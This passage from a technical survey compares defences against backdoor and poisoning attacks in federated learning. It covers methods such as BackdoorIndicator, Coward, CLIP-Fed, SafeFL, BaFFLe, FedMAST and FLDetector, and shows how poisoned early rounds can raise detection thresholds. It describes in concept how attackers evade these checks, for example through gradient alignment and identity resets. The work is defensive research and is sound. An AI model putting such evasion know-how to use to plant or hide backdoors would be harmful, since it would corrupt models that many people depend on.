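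In Li and Dai's CIFAR-10 tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and client data were very uneven (Dirichlet α = 0.2). One attacker took part in 250 rounds, starting at round 400, 800 or 1,200. For the 16 attacks that began at round 1,200, BackdoorIndicator had a mean recall of 80% and a mean false positive rate of 21%, so the server discarded about two of the nine honest updates per round on average. The mean attack success rate was 13%, compared with 72% without a defence.

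### When the planted images are a poor choice

Li and Dai suggest that even random noise could serve as indicator data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Coward* and found that it makes the false positives much worse. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. If an honest client's model classifies every indicator image as a frog, it matches the planted label on every image labelled "frog", so it scores 100% for that class and the server rejects it.

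Coward reverses the check by having the server plant a mark that malicious training tends to erase because backdoors aimed at different classes interfere with each other. The server first trains the model to assign each class of unrelated images to a fixed class of the real task. It then adds its own trigger to a fifth of the images and trains the model to classify those as one chosen class. After local training, the server rejects any client whose model assigns fewer than 5% of the marked images to that class. An honest model that favours the chosen class by chance now passes the check.

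The table gives the false positive rates of both methods with different planted images. The attacks began at round 1,000, and the server again picked ten of 100 clients per round. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Task | Planted images | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 57.4% | 12.7% |
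| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 2.2% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 1.5% |
| EMNIST | Noise | 73.5% | 4.8% |

Recall was at least 95% in every row for both methods, and the backdoors failed. Poor indicator images therefore made BackdoorIndicator exclude honest clients but did not weaken its security. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival method, but Li and Dai's own false positive rates on CIFAR-10, between 15% and 41%, are no better.

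Coward also did better than BackdoorIndicator when client data were more uneven. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3, it had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 9.6%, compared with 93% and 31.0% for BackdoorIndicator. Li and colleagues note that honest clients' models can lose the mark when their data are very skewed, so the clients with the most unusual data are again the most likely to be wrongly excluded.

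Both methods can work when most clients are malicious. When 70% of clients were attackers using the same backdoor, Coward had a recall of 100% and BackdoorIndicator 99.4%. When the attackers pursued different targets, recall fell to 86.2% for Coward and 81.3% for BackdoorIndicator.

Coward depends on attackers not knowing which class the server chose. Attackers who guessed a new class every round and planted a similar mark reduced recall to 62.5%, though the ASR rose to only 22.9%. An attacker who simply happens to aim at the server's chosen class may also pass, because the attack should strengthen the mark if backdoors with the same target reinforce each other. The main tests used class 0 for the attack and class 8 for the mark, so they do not cover this case.

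### Learning honest updates from public data

A server can also use public data to produce examples of honest updates. In a method Suyi Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server trains a model on a public dataset, records the updates, and fits an autoencoder to them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It should reconstruct honest updates well and malicious ones badly, so the server rejects updates whose reconstruction error is above the round's average. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is above average, so this cutoff rejects honest clients even in rounds without an attacker.

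In 2022, Raza and colleagues combined a reference model trained on public data with a second model, the auditor, which learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it. They applied the method to heart recordings and to recognising people's activities from sensor readings.

For these two methods, the public data must resemble the clients' data much more closely than BackdoorIndicator's images do. An autoencoder trained only on one population's updates may reconstruct another population's honest updates poorly. An unrepresentative root dataset has the same problem, and using public data does not solve it.

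### A vision-language model as teacher

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, can classify images from the class names alone, without further training. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a defence called CLIP-Fed. After the server combines the clients' updates into one model, CLIP acts as a teacher for that model; it is not used to evaluate the updates themselves.

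The server first has a multimodal language model generate training images from descriptions such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves", then adjusts their size and pixel statistics to match the target dataset. It also adds noise at the image frequencies that a visible trigger disturbs most. The noisy images keep their correct labels, so training on them should teach the model to ignore similar disturbances.

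In each round, the server clusters the clients' models and averages a cluster that contains at least half of them. This step assumes an honest majority. The server then trains the averaged model on the generated images in two ways. The first pulls the model's internal features for each image towards CLIP's features for the same class and away from those of other classes. The second minimises

L = CE(y, p) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

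Here p is the model's set of class probabilities for an image, q is CLIP's and y is the correct label. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from CLIP's, and β sets its weight. CLIP has not learned the attacker's link between trigger and target class, so training the model to match CLIP's probabilities should weaken that link in the model.

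Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed with 100 clients and uneven data, but do not state when the attacks began. Against a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR from 96.11% to 2.77%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 97.12% to 0.39%. The defence also remained effective as the share of attackers grew, with an ASR of 4.93% on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and 40% malicious clients.

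Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.87% to 81.50% in the patch-trigger test. The extra training at the server probably taught the model part of the task, which makes it hard to tell how much the clients contributed. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a model trained only on CLIP's answers and the generated images, which would be useful. If such a model were nearly as accurate, the operator might not need federated learning for this task.

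Gai and colleagues removed each of the two teaching steps in turn and found that both helped. On CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger, the ASR was 2.62% with both steps, 6.30% without the feature step and 7.37% without the probability step. They did not test the defence without clustering. That test would matter to operators who use secure aggregation, because they see only the combined model, which is enough for the teaching but not for clustering.

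The obvious risk is a poor teacher, and the experiments hardly test for it. Three versions of CLIP all worked well on CIFAR-10, which shows everyday animals and vehicles that CLIP already recognises. The other datasets were CIFAR-100 and a variant of CIFAR-10. On specialised medical images, CLIP could be wrong often enough to damage the model. For network traffic records, the operator would need a different kind of teacher altogether. CLIP-Fed also needs a CLIP model without a backdoor, so the operator has to trust that model's supplier.

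### SafeFL and its synthetic data

SafeFL, the defence in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, needs no outside data or model. The server makes its test examples from the global models of the first 25 or 30 rounds. To do this, the server uses dataset condensation, which searches for a few artificial examples that train a network much as the full dataset would.

Each stored model is the average of that round's largest cluster of client models, which the server finds with an algorithm called K-means. The server then starts with 100 artificial examples and repeats the following procedure thousands of times. It picks a stored model wₛ at random and trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, which gives a model ŵ. It compares ŵ with wₛ₊₁₅, the model that the clients reached 15 rounds later, and changes the examples and their labels so as to reduce

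‖ŵ − wₛ₊₁₅‖²

Suppose a model has one parameter, and its stored value was 2.0 in round 3 and 2.6 in round 18. Training on good artificial examples for 15 steps would move the parameter from 2.0 to 2.6, even if the examples did not look like real photographs.

From then on, the server measures each client's loss on the artificial examples. One version, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and averages the models whose losses fall in the largest cluster. The other, SafeFL-ML, accepts only clients at or below the median loss and gives more weight to those with lower losses.

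The opening rounds can include attacks, and in the main experiments 30% of clients attacked throughout. But the first clustering has to remove most of the attackers' influence. If attackers stayed in the largest cluster and moved the round-18 value to 2.9, the artificial examples would train the model to reach 2.9, and the attackers' later models would look correct.

SafeFL-CL's detection depends heavily on this step. When the researchers replaced K-means in the opening rounds with another clustering algorithm, mean-shift, and left the later step unchanged, the share of clients classified correctly on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 72% under an attack that splits the trigger among clients, and from 100% to 83% under an attack with enlarged updates. A server that accepted every client would classify 70% of clients correctly, so 72% is barely better than no detection.

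SafeFL relies on K-means finding an honest cluster from round 1, rather than on attack-free rounds. This worked in tests with up to 40% malicious clients. It also worked when each client held only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where SafeFL-CL classified at least 92% of clients correctly under every attack.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, with all 100 clients taking part in every round, seven backdoor attacks had ASRs between 3% and 6% against SafeFL-CL, compared with 20% to 57% against FLTrust. When the server picked only a fifth of the clients per round, SafeFL-CL still classified at least 92% of them correctly. The number of artificial examples mattered more, since accuracy under one mixed attack fell from 98% with 150 examples to 72% with ten.

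### Problems with the SafeFL results

Some of the published accuracy figures for SafeFL-ML are inconsistent with its rule, which rejects half of the clients in every round, whatever their losses. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, even a perfect ranking would reject 20 honest ones, so at most 80% of the decisions could be correct. The paper reports 89% to 95% for the six main attacks on CIFAR-10. With no attackers, the rule should classify half of the clients correctly, but the paper reports 94%. Either the experiments used a different rule or the figures contain an error.

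The false positive and false negative rates also appear to be swapped. With 70 honest and 30 malicious clients, the CIFAR-10 rates generally match the reported accuracy only if the two columns are switched. For example, one entry for FLAME, a competing defence, lists a false positive rate of 9%, a false negative rate of 28% and an accuracy of 78%. These rates would give an accuracy of 85% as printed and 78% when swapped. Anyone comparing SafeFL's false positives with another paper's should therefore check which column they are using.

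These errors do not rule out the results for SafeFL-CL, which has no fixed rejection rate, but they are a reason for independent replication. Evidence about adaptive attackers is also limited. The paper's adaptive attack uses full knowledge of SafeFL but is designed to ruin accuracy. A backdoor attacker with the same knowledge could try to keep the loss on typical inputs low while planting the backdoor, but the experiments do not test this.

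SafeFL also creates a privacy risk. Its artificial examples summarise what the model learned from the clients' private data, and the paper acknowledges that storing and using many global models could expose information about those data. Clients can reduce the risk by adding noise to their models, but this somewhat lowers accuracy.

FilterFL also generates its own data. The server compares successive global models, generates images that reflect what the newer model has learned, and searches them for likely triggers. The comparison works best when the older model is clean, because a backdoor already present in both models is not newly learned, so the start of training is important here too.

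### Asking clients to check one another

Clients hold the most relevant test data, so a server can ask some of them to validate the others' models. FLShield has clients test candidate models on their own data, and the server uses their reports to decide what to include. In CrowdGuard, clients examine how the hidden layers of each model respond to their data and report which models look poisoned. BaFFLe instead has clients vote on the new global model.

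The server needs no data for this, but it needs enough honest validators. Attackers can also become validators and approve backdoored models or reject honest ones. CrowdGuard clusters the validators' reports to limit the influence of false ones, which works only if honest reports outnumber false ones. Selecting validators at random does not guarantee an honest majority, because the number of attackers selected varies, as it does in training rounds.

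Honest validators can also disagree. An update from a children's hospital may not improve the model on the data of a hospital that treats only adults. If the adult hospital votes against the update for that reason, its vote has the same effect as an unrepresentative root dataset. A panel of validators covers more kinds of data than one server can, but it may still include nobody with data from a rare group.

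Validation also gives clients access to models that would normally go only to the server, and those models can leak information about their training data. CrowdGuard addresses this with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the rest of the machine. These environments can also prove which program is running, but not that the data a validator feeds into it are genuine. The operator must also trust the hardware maker, and every validating device needs suitable hardware, which is easier to arrange among a few hospitals than across millions of phones.

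### What "data-free" leaves out

None of the defences in the table needs clean task data at the server, so all of them could be called data-free in the usual sense, but their other requirements differ greatly.

| Defence | What the defender still needs | Honest majority? |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | Unrelated images and a suitable threshold | No |
| Coward | Unrelated images or noise, and a secret target class | No |
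| CLIP-Fed | CLIP, the class names and an image generator | Yes |
| SafeFL | Stored models from the opening rounds | Yes, from round 1 |
| FLShield and CrowdGuard | Clients with clean data who report honestly | Yes, among validators |

Coward with random noise comes closest to being literally "data-free". Its recall was at least 99% on all three datasets, with false positive rates between 4.4% and 12.7%. But those tests started at round 1,000, so the server was embedding its mark in a model that was already well trained.

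The label also doesn't cover the data used to choose a threshold. BackdoorIndicator uses 95% for CIFAR-10 and 85% for CIFAR-100, so an operator with a new task would need trial runs to find a suitable value, as with SURA. Coward's use of 5% on all three of its datasets is encouraging, but these were all image tasks with the same network design.

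## Defences that learn normal behaviour from earlier rounds

A defence that uses past rounds as its reference may need those rounds to be free of attacks, to reach a minimum number before it can compute its scores, or to include clients it can recognise when they return. These requirements are independent. An operator who can't guarantee clean early rounds may still be able to wait for fifty rounds, and an operator who can do both may have anonymous clients.

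### BaFFLe: voting on sudden changes in errors

A new backdoor tends to change the mistakes a model makes on ordinary inputs, at least for one or two classes. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients look for such changes in every new global model. Each round works as follows:

1. The server combines the updates into a new model and picks ten clients at random as validators. It sends them the new model and the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted. The number ℓ is the look-back, normally 20.
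2. Each validator runs all these models on its own data. For every class, it records how many of its examples belong to the class but get a wrong answer, and how many the model wrongly puts in the class, both as shares of all its examples.
3. It subtracts each model's error rates from those of the model before. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers that describe one step of training.
4. It computes a local outlier factor for the newest step. This factor compares how close a point lies to its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours lie to theirs. Values near 1 are ordinary, and larger values mean that the point is isolated.
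5. It votes to reject the new model if this factor is higher than the average factor of the latest accepted steps (the last five, for a look-back of 20).
6. If at least five validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and continues from the previous one.

Suppose a validator holds 100 images, and recent models misclassified two or three of its cars. The error for cars then changes by at most 0.01 from one model to the next. If the new model misclassifies seven cars, the error changes by at least 0.04, which is much larger than any of the previous twenty changes.

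The server needs only the combined model, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. Validators don't need to have taken part before, but they do have to download the history, which is about 200 MB for twenty models of 10 MB each. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 MB.

The BaFFLe experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, with 3,550. Ten clients trained in each round, and a single malicious client tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. The table shows results when only clients voted, for one of the three tested splits of the data between clients and server. A false positive here means that the server discards a clean round, including the updates from all ten clients.

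| Look-back | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a look-back window of ten, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, regardless of how the data was divided or who did the validating. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the window was too short. On CIFAR-10, a window of 30 was too long, perhaps because it contained enough mildly unusual steps to make a poisoned step look less isolated.

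An operator would not notice BaFFLe's failure on FEMNIST in normal use, because it rejected no clean rounds with either a look-back of 10, where it failed, or 20, where it worked perfectly. Only simulated attacks reveal the difference, as with FLTrust's unbalanced root datasets.

The vote is useful because it reduces false rejections. When the server validated alone, with a look-back of 20, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 rounds, compared with 2% to 4% when clients voted. However, Andreina and colleagues estimate that if half of the honest validators misjudge a model, the scheme tolerates at most three malicious validators in ten.

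### What the early-poisoning test covers

The results in the table come from very favourable conditions. The model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. Another 20 clean rounds filled the look-back window, and the attacks came 10, 15 and 20 rounds after that.

Andreina and colleagues also ran a harder test, which could easily be mistaken for proof that BaFFLe doesn't need clean early rounds. They trained a model from scratch for 800 rounds, poisoned it at rounds 100 and 300, and only then switched the defence on, at round 500 according to the paper's method description or round 530 according to its results. The paper also gives the number of later attacks as ten in one place and twelve in another. The two early backdoors faded almost at once on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on FEMNIST. Once active, BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attacks.

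This is good evidence that an isolated early attack does little lasting harm, since an immature model quickly loses a backdoor. But the history BaFFLe used was clean. The last early attack was at round 300, and a defence that starts at round 500 with a look-back of 20 uses models from about round 480 onwards. The model therefore had about 180 attack-free rounds in which to recover.

BaFFLe measures changes between consecutive models, so a persistent attacker would pose a different problem. If attackers planted a backdoor before the defence was switched on and maintained it, every model in the window would contain it. Consecutive models would make the same mistakes, so the change between them would be close to zero. An honest round that removed the backdoor could even look suspicious, and the validators would then vote to keep the backdoored model. The experiments do not include an attacker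 who is active in every round from the start.

BaFFLe needs about 20 clean accepted models. It can tolerate attacks from before those models were accepted if the effects have worn off by then.

### FedMAST: a stored history of 50 clean rounds

FedMAST, which Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, judges individual updates instead of the combined model. The server describes each update with 22 measurements, such as its length, its direction relative to the round's average, and the share of the change that falls in the network's last layer. Three checks use these measurements:

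- The round check looks for measurements far from those of the other clients in the same round.
- The pair check looks at two related measurements together, because an attacker who makes one look normal may distort the other.
- The history check compares the client with updates that the server accepted in the past.

The history check essentially computes |x − m| / s, where x is a measurement, m is the median of that measurement in the stored history and s is its typical spread. If the last layer usually accounts for 20% of an update, with a spread of 2 percentage points, a client whose last layer accounts for 30% scores 5. The server normally rejects a client that fails at least two of the three checks.

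A fourth check, for drift, can by itself reject a client. It tracks each client across the rounds in which it appears and adds up small shifts in how much of a layer's update a few dominant directions account for. A single shift may mean nothing, but an attacker who keeps pushing in the same way builds up a high score. The check does not apply to a client until that client has appeared five times.

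In the main experiments, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round for 200 rounds, with moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data (Dirichlet α = 0.9). Against six attacks, the mean ASR over the last 100 rounds was between 0.9% and 2.6%. FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates.

The server began each of these runs with a stored history from 50 earlier rounds of plain averaging without attackers, so they were not cold starts, even though four of the six attacks could start in round 1. The history was read-only during the run. Like a root dataset, it was a trusted reference, and an operator would need some way to obtain one. A supervised pilot with known participants might provide one if their updates resembled those of the eventual clients.

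The rejections fell heavily on a few honest clients. Across the six experiments, five of the clients' datasets accounted for 6.5% of appearances by honest clients but 33.2% of wrongful rejections. The server rejected 69.2% of honest updates from these datasets, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall. In a closer look at one attack, with more uneven data, the five most affected clients had a similar mix of classes to the other clients, so checking class balance would not have identified them in advance.

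### FedMAST without its stored history

FedMAST can also build its history during training. It then uses the first two rounds as a warm-up and keeps accepted updates that look low-risk in a rolling buffer of up to 20 rounds. Subramanian and colleagues tested this cold start with one malicious client attacking in every round. The server accepted the malicious updates in the two warm-up rounds, when the ASR was 19.89% and then 20.50%. It rejected all 98 malicious updates after that.

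This result is encouraging, and it allows for a little contamination, since up to two malicious updates could have entered the new history. But the attack was constrain-and-scale, a version of model replacement in which the attacker trains the backdoor while staying close to the global model and may then enlarge the update. FedMAST catches this attack without relying much on earlier rounds. In the main run, the round check alone flagged 86.5% of the malicious updates and the pair check 90.5%.

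Layer-wise gradient alignment is much harder to catch. In this attack, malicious clients steer each layer of their update towards the direction honest updates take. The round, pair and history checks each flagged less than 2% of these updates, while the drift check flagged 89%. Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of FedMAST to see how much each contributed against this attack:

| Version | Recall | ASR | False positive rate |
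|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedMAST | 99.67% | 1.18% | 23.00% |
| Without the history | 67.49% | 5.70% | 18.17% |
| Without the drift check | 29.63% | 24.14% | 24.97% |

Without the history, the server accepted about a third of the malicious updates, although the attack success rate stayed fairly low. This result is a better guide than the cold-start test to how FedMAST might perform against a careful attacker when no clean history exists.

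The size of the drop is uncertain because the runs apparently had different lengths. A recall of 67.49% matches 164 detections out of 243, which fits three attackers per round for 81 rounds. A recall of 99.67% matches 299 out of 300, but no number of detections out of 243 gives that figure. In the main run of 200 rounds, FedMAST with its stored history had a recall of 92.27% against the same attack. Losing the history may therefore reduce recall by closer to 25 percentage points than 32.

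Nobody has published a cold-start test of FedMAST against gradient alignment. Such a test would be informative because the drift check needs five appearances per client. When the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, a client makes its fifth appearance at round 50 on average. Until then, the server would have to rely on the three checks that barely detect this attack.

The drift check tracks pseudonyms, so an attacker who could return under a new one would start with a clean record. Subramanian and colleagues leave such identity resets for future work, along with attackers who optimise directly against the drift score.

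### FLDetector: predicting each client's next update

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses earlier rounds but does not require them to be free of attacks. It starts from the idea that an honest client's updates follow from its data and the current model, so they should change predictably as the model changes. A malicious client makes up its updates, so they should be less consistent from round to round.

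The server predicts client i's next gradient from its last one:

ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is what the client sent in the previous round, and wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the change in the global model since then. The matrix Hₜ estimates the Hessian, which describes how fast gradients change as the model changes. The server can't compute each client's Hessian without seeing that client's data, so it estimates one matrix for all clients from the last ten changes in the global model and in the combined gradient.

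Suppose a model has one parameter, a client last sent 0.40, the parameter has since moved by −0.1, and H is 1.5. The server predicts that the client will next send 0.40 + 1.5 × (−0.1) = 0.25. If the client sends 0.27, the error is 0.02. Suppose a second client's error is 0.03 and a third's is 0.35. The server divides each error by the total, 0.40, to get shares of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.875. A client's suspicion score is the average of its share over the last ten rounds.

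The server then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and treats the group with the higher scores as malicious. It permanently removes those clients and restarts training without them. Restarting discards the old model along with any backdoor planted before detection, but the server has to repeat those rounds.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues start detection at round 50 because they found the first few dozen rounds unstable. By default, the malicious clients attack in every round, including the first 50. In a test with one attack on CIFAR-10, starting detection earlier, from as early as round 10, reduced its accuracy only slightly, and it still stopped the attack. In a separate experiment, attacks came and went in blocks of 50 rounds, beginning with a clean block. The attack started at round 50, and FLDetector found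 the malicious clients at around round 60.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 clients for two datasets and 300 for the third, and assumed "for simplicity" that every client took part in every round. This is a large assumption because the formula needs the client's gradient from the round immediately before. A phone that returns after several weeks has no recent gradient to predict from.

With 28% of clients malicious, FLDetector found every attacker on FEMNIST under four attacks and four aggregation rules. It wrongly removed between 0% and 20% of honest clients, depending on the setting. Under the attack with enlarged updates, it removed 20% of them with plain averaging but at most 3% with three more robust rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust rules keep the attackers' influence out of the combined gradient, which makes the estimate of H more accurate. Contamination therefore affects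 FLDetector through H, which all the clients share.

The choice of aggregation rule also affects whether the backdoor remains after detection. On MNIST, FLDetector missed three of the 28 attackers who enlarged their updates (11%). With plain averaging, those three kept the ASR at 99.6% after the restart. On CIFAR-10, where the server took the median of each parameter, FLDetector lowered the ASR of the same attack from 91.2% to 2.4%.

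Later tests have been much less favourable, especially when client data were very uneven or the malicious clients changed from round to round. A defence that averages each client's score over ten rounds is slow to detect an attack by a client that behaved honestly in the first nine.

### Other ways to use the past

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecast all the clients' models together. Their method, FLANDERS, puts the models from one round side by side as the columns of a matrix Θ and fits two further matrices, A and B, so that

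Θₜ ≈ A Θₜ₋₁ B

The server scores each client by the squared distance between the client's actual model and the forecast, and keeps the clients with the lowest scores. To limit computation, it compares only a sample of the parameters, usually 500. If a client was absent from the previous round, the server uses the current global model in place of the forecast.

The defence has no forecast for the first round. Gabrielli and colleagues point out that if the server uses plain averaging in that round, attackers who poison it may also go unnoticed in the second. They recommend using a robust aggregation rule for the first round, so that the defence doesn't need a clean start as long as honest clients outnumber attackers in that round.

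In its own tests, FLANDERS often identified all the malicious clients and no others, even when they made up 80% of the total. However, the server knew how many clients to discard, and the attacks aimed to ruin accuracy, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors. All 100 clients took part in every round of the main tests. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that the method suits small groups of organisations better than phones. If a server picked 1,000 phones at random from ten million each round, only about one round in ten would include a phone from the previous round.

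FoolsGold, proposed by Fung and colleagues in 2018, adds up the updates each client has sent so far and compares the totals. Clients working towards the same backdoor should have unusually similar totals, so the server gives less weight to clients whose totals are that similar. The defence can start in the first round and needs no clean history, but the server must be able to recognise each client from round to round. Andreina and colleagues note that it also relies on the attacker using several clients, so a single malicious client can evade it.

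Centred clipping carries only one thing over at the server, the previous round's combined update. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). The server measures how far each new update lies from that centre v and cuts the difference to a maximum length τ:

v′ = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is client i's contribution and n is the number of clients. If the centre is 0.2, the limit is 0.3 and three clients send 0.4, 0.3 and −3.0, their differences from the centre are 0.2, 0.1 and −3.2. The server cuts the last difference to −0.3. The three differences then add up to zero, so the result stays at 0.2, whereas a plain average would be −0.77.

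Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of its latest gradient, so the noise in honest clients' gradients cancels out over time. The server doesn't have to recognise clients from one round to the next, but clients have to take part often enough to keep their averages current. The method limits how much one client can change the model in a round but does not try to identify attackers, so a backdoor update within the limit is accepted unchanged.

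Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use earlier rounds only to decide whether to inspect the clients' models more closely. The server compares each client's model with the last global model and with the same client's previous model. If any of these similarities falls below a threshold, a second stage removes the clients whose models lie unusually far from the last global model. The second stage always runs in the first round, when the server has no earlier models and instead estimates a reference from the client models that agree best with one another. The method can therefore start without earlier rounds, and the paper's experiments train models from scratch.

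Han and colleagues call the removal step the "3σ rule", but in most experiments they set the cutoff only half a standard deviation above the mean. If honest clients' distances follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, this cutoff would remove about 31% of honest clients whenever the second stage ran without an attacker present, whereas a cutoff at three standard deviations would remove very few.

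The standard version assumes that every client takes part in every round. For systems that sample clients, Han and colleagues propose keeping each client's last model and using the global model when the stored one is too old. To resist attackers who know the defence, they drop stored models and compare only the models sent in the current round, because every client receives the global model and can tailor an update to it.

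### How much of the past each method needs

| Method | Clean early rounds? | Rounds needed first | Must recognise clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | Yes, those in the look-back window | About 20 | No |
| FedMAST with stored history | Yes, 50 from an earlier run | None, but the drift check needs five appearances per client | Yes |
| FedMAST from a cold start | No, but the warm-up is unprotected | Two, and the same five appearances | Yes |
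| FLDetector | No | 50 by default | Yes, in consecutive rounds |
| FLANDERS | No, if a robust rule covers round 1 | One | Yes, in consecutive rounds |
| FoolsGold | No | None | Yes |
| Centred clipping | No | None | No, but clients keep a running average |
| Han and colleagues' detector | No | None | Yes, or it falls back on the global model |

A method with a "no" in the second column may still require some trust. FLANDERS and Han and colleagues' detector both start by looking for agreement among the clients of the first round, which assumes that most of them are honest.

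The number of rounds to wait before detection starts is usually chosen by trial and error, like FLDetector's 50. *DeMAC* (2023), which scores clients by the size of their gradients, instead decides automatically when to start, using a record of past changes to the global model. This saves the operator from guessing, and the record does not depend on recognising clients. But an attacker present from the first round also influences the record, so the operator still needs to know whether the early rounds were clean.

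### How poisoned rounds move a stored threshold

A BaFFLe validator votes to reject any step whose outlier factor is above the average for recent accepted steps. Suppose the last five accepted steps have factors of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 1.0. If a poisoned step with a factor of 3.5 gets through and replaces the oldest value, the average rises to 1.5, and a more careful attack with a factor of 1.4 now passes. Later attacks of the same kind may also get lower factors, because the accepted poisoned step has become one of their neighbours.

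How quickly contamination does damage depends on the statistic used to set the threshold. Suppose a server stores the lengths of ten past updates. The honest values are 1.0 four times, 1.1 and 0.9 twice each, and 1.2 and 0.8 once each. The attacker's updates have length 2.0. In the table, poisoned updates replace some of the values of 1.0. One threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations. The other is the median plus three times a robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.48, which FedMAST also uses.

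| Poisoned updates among ten | Threshold from the mean | Threshold from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.48 |

If the threshold is based on the mean, a single poisoned update in the history lets every later one through. A threshold based on the median still works with two poisoned updates but fails with four, well before they make up half of the history. The server was already accepting honest clients before the thresholds rose, so an operator who watches only rejections would see nothing wrong.

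Centred clipping recovers better from a bad start. If attackers have already pushed the centre in the earlier example to −1.0, the server cuts the three differences to 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, so the centre rises by 0.1. If the clients keep sending the same values, the centre reaches zero after ten rounds and then approaches 0.2. The honest majority corrects the centre, but the model moves in the wrong direction in the meantime.

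Several methods try to keep poisoned updates out of their records of earlier rounds. FLANDERS replaces a suspicious model in its history with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that without this step, a client that sent two poisoned models in a row would get a normal anomaly score for the second, because the two would resemble each other. A client that returned to honest training would still get a high score, because its honest model would differ from the poisoned one before it.

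FedMAST adds nothing to its rolling history after a round that it flags as suspicious. This protects the history but can stop it from growing. In the main runs, FedMAST flagged 81% of the attacked rounds under constrain-and-scale and 98% under gradient alignment. If the same happened after a cold start, the history would consist mostly of the two unprotected warm-up rounds for a long time. A read-only history avoids both problems, but it can become outdated because honest updates change as the model matures. FedMAST partly allows for this by ignoring one of its historical comparisons when the whole round is very far from the stored values.

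These precautions work only on updates that the defence has already flagged, so a poisoned update that passes as normal can still move a threshold unnoticed. To find out how many such updates a defence can tolerate, a tester could deliberately add malicious updates to the stored rounds, starting with one in ten, and then measure recall. The BaFFLe experiments do not include this test. FedMAST's cold start, with its two warm-up rounds, comes close to it, but unintentionally.

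## Attacks that begin before the model or the defence has settled

When an experiment starts with attack-free rounds, the model gets through its early training, when it changes fastest, before any attack begins. A defence that uses earlier rounds also builds up a history of rounds without attacks. If either of these affects the result much, a good result may not apply to a system where attackers are present from the first round.

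### Why early backdoors tend to fade

The main argument for ignoring early attacks comes from a 2018 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts for 10,000 rounds and planted the same backdoor at different points in training, each time in a single round. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon faded, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

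They attribute this to how honest updates combine. Early in training, updates from all clients teach the model the same things, such as frequent words, so the updates add up to a large change. Later updates mostly reflect patterns specific to individual clients and largely cancel out.

Suppose a backdoor has lowered a parameter by 0.3. In an early round, three honest clients might send updates of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6. Their average, +0.5, more than reverses the backdoor's effect. Near convergence, the same clients might send +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which average zero, so the backdoor stays.

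Later work fits this account. The early backdoors in the BaFFLe experiments also faded. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues attacked a word predictor after 5,000 clean rounds and a sentiment classifier after 2,000. Both backdoors kept an ASR above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack stopped.

Besides the age of the model, the server learning rate and the aggregation rule matter. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate makes a backdoor take hold faster during the attack and fade faster afterwards. In their CIFAR-10 tests, a backdoor triggered by a small patch stayed above an ASR of 50% for 263 rounds after the attack under plain averaging, but for only 20 rounds under trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each parameter.

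If early backdoors fade and late ones last, a late attack on a mature model is in one respect a harder test for the defence. Such an attack is also realistic, because operators often keep training models on new data after deploying them.

### Limits of the fading argument

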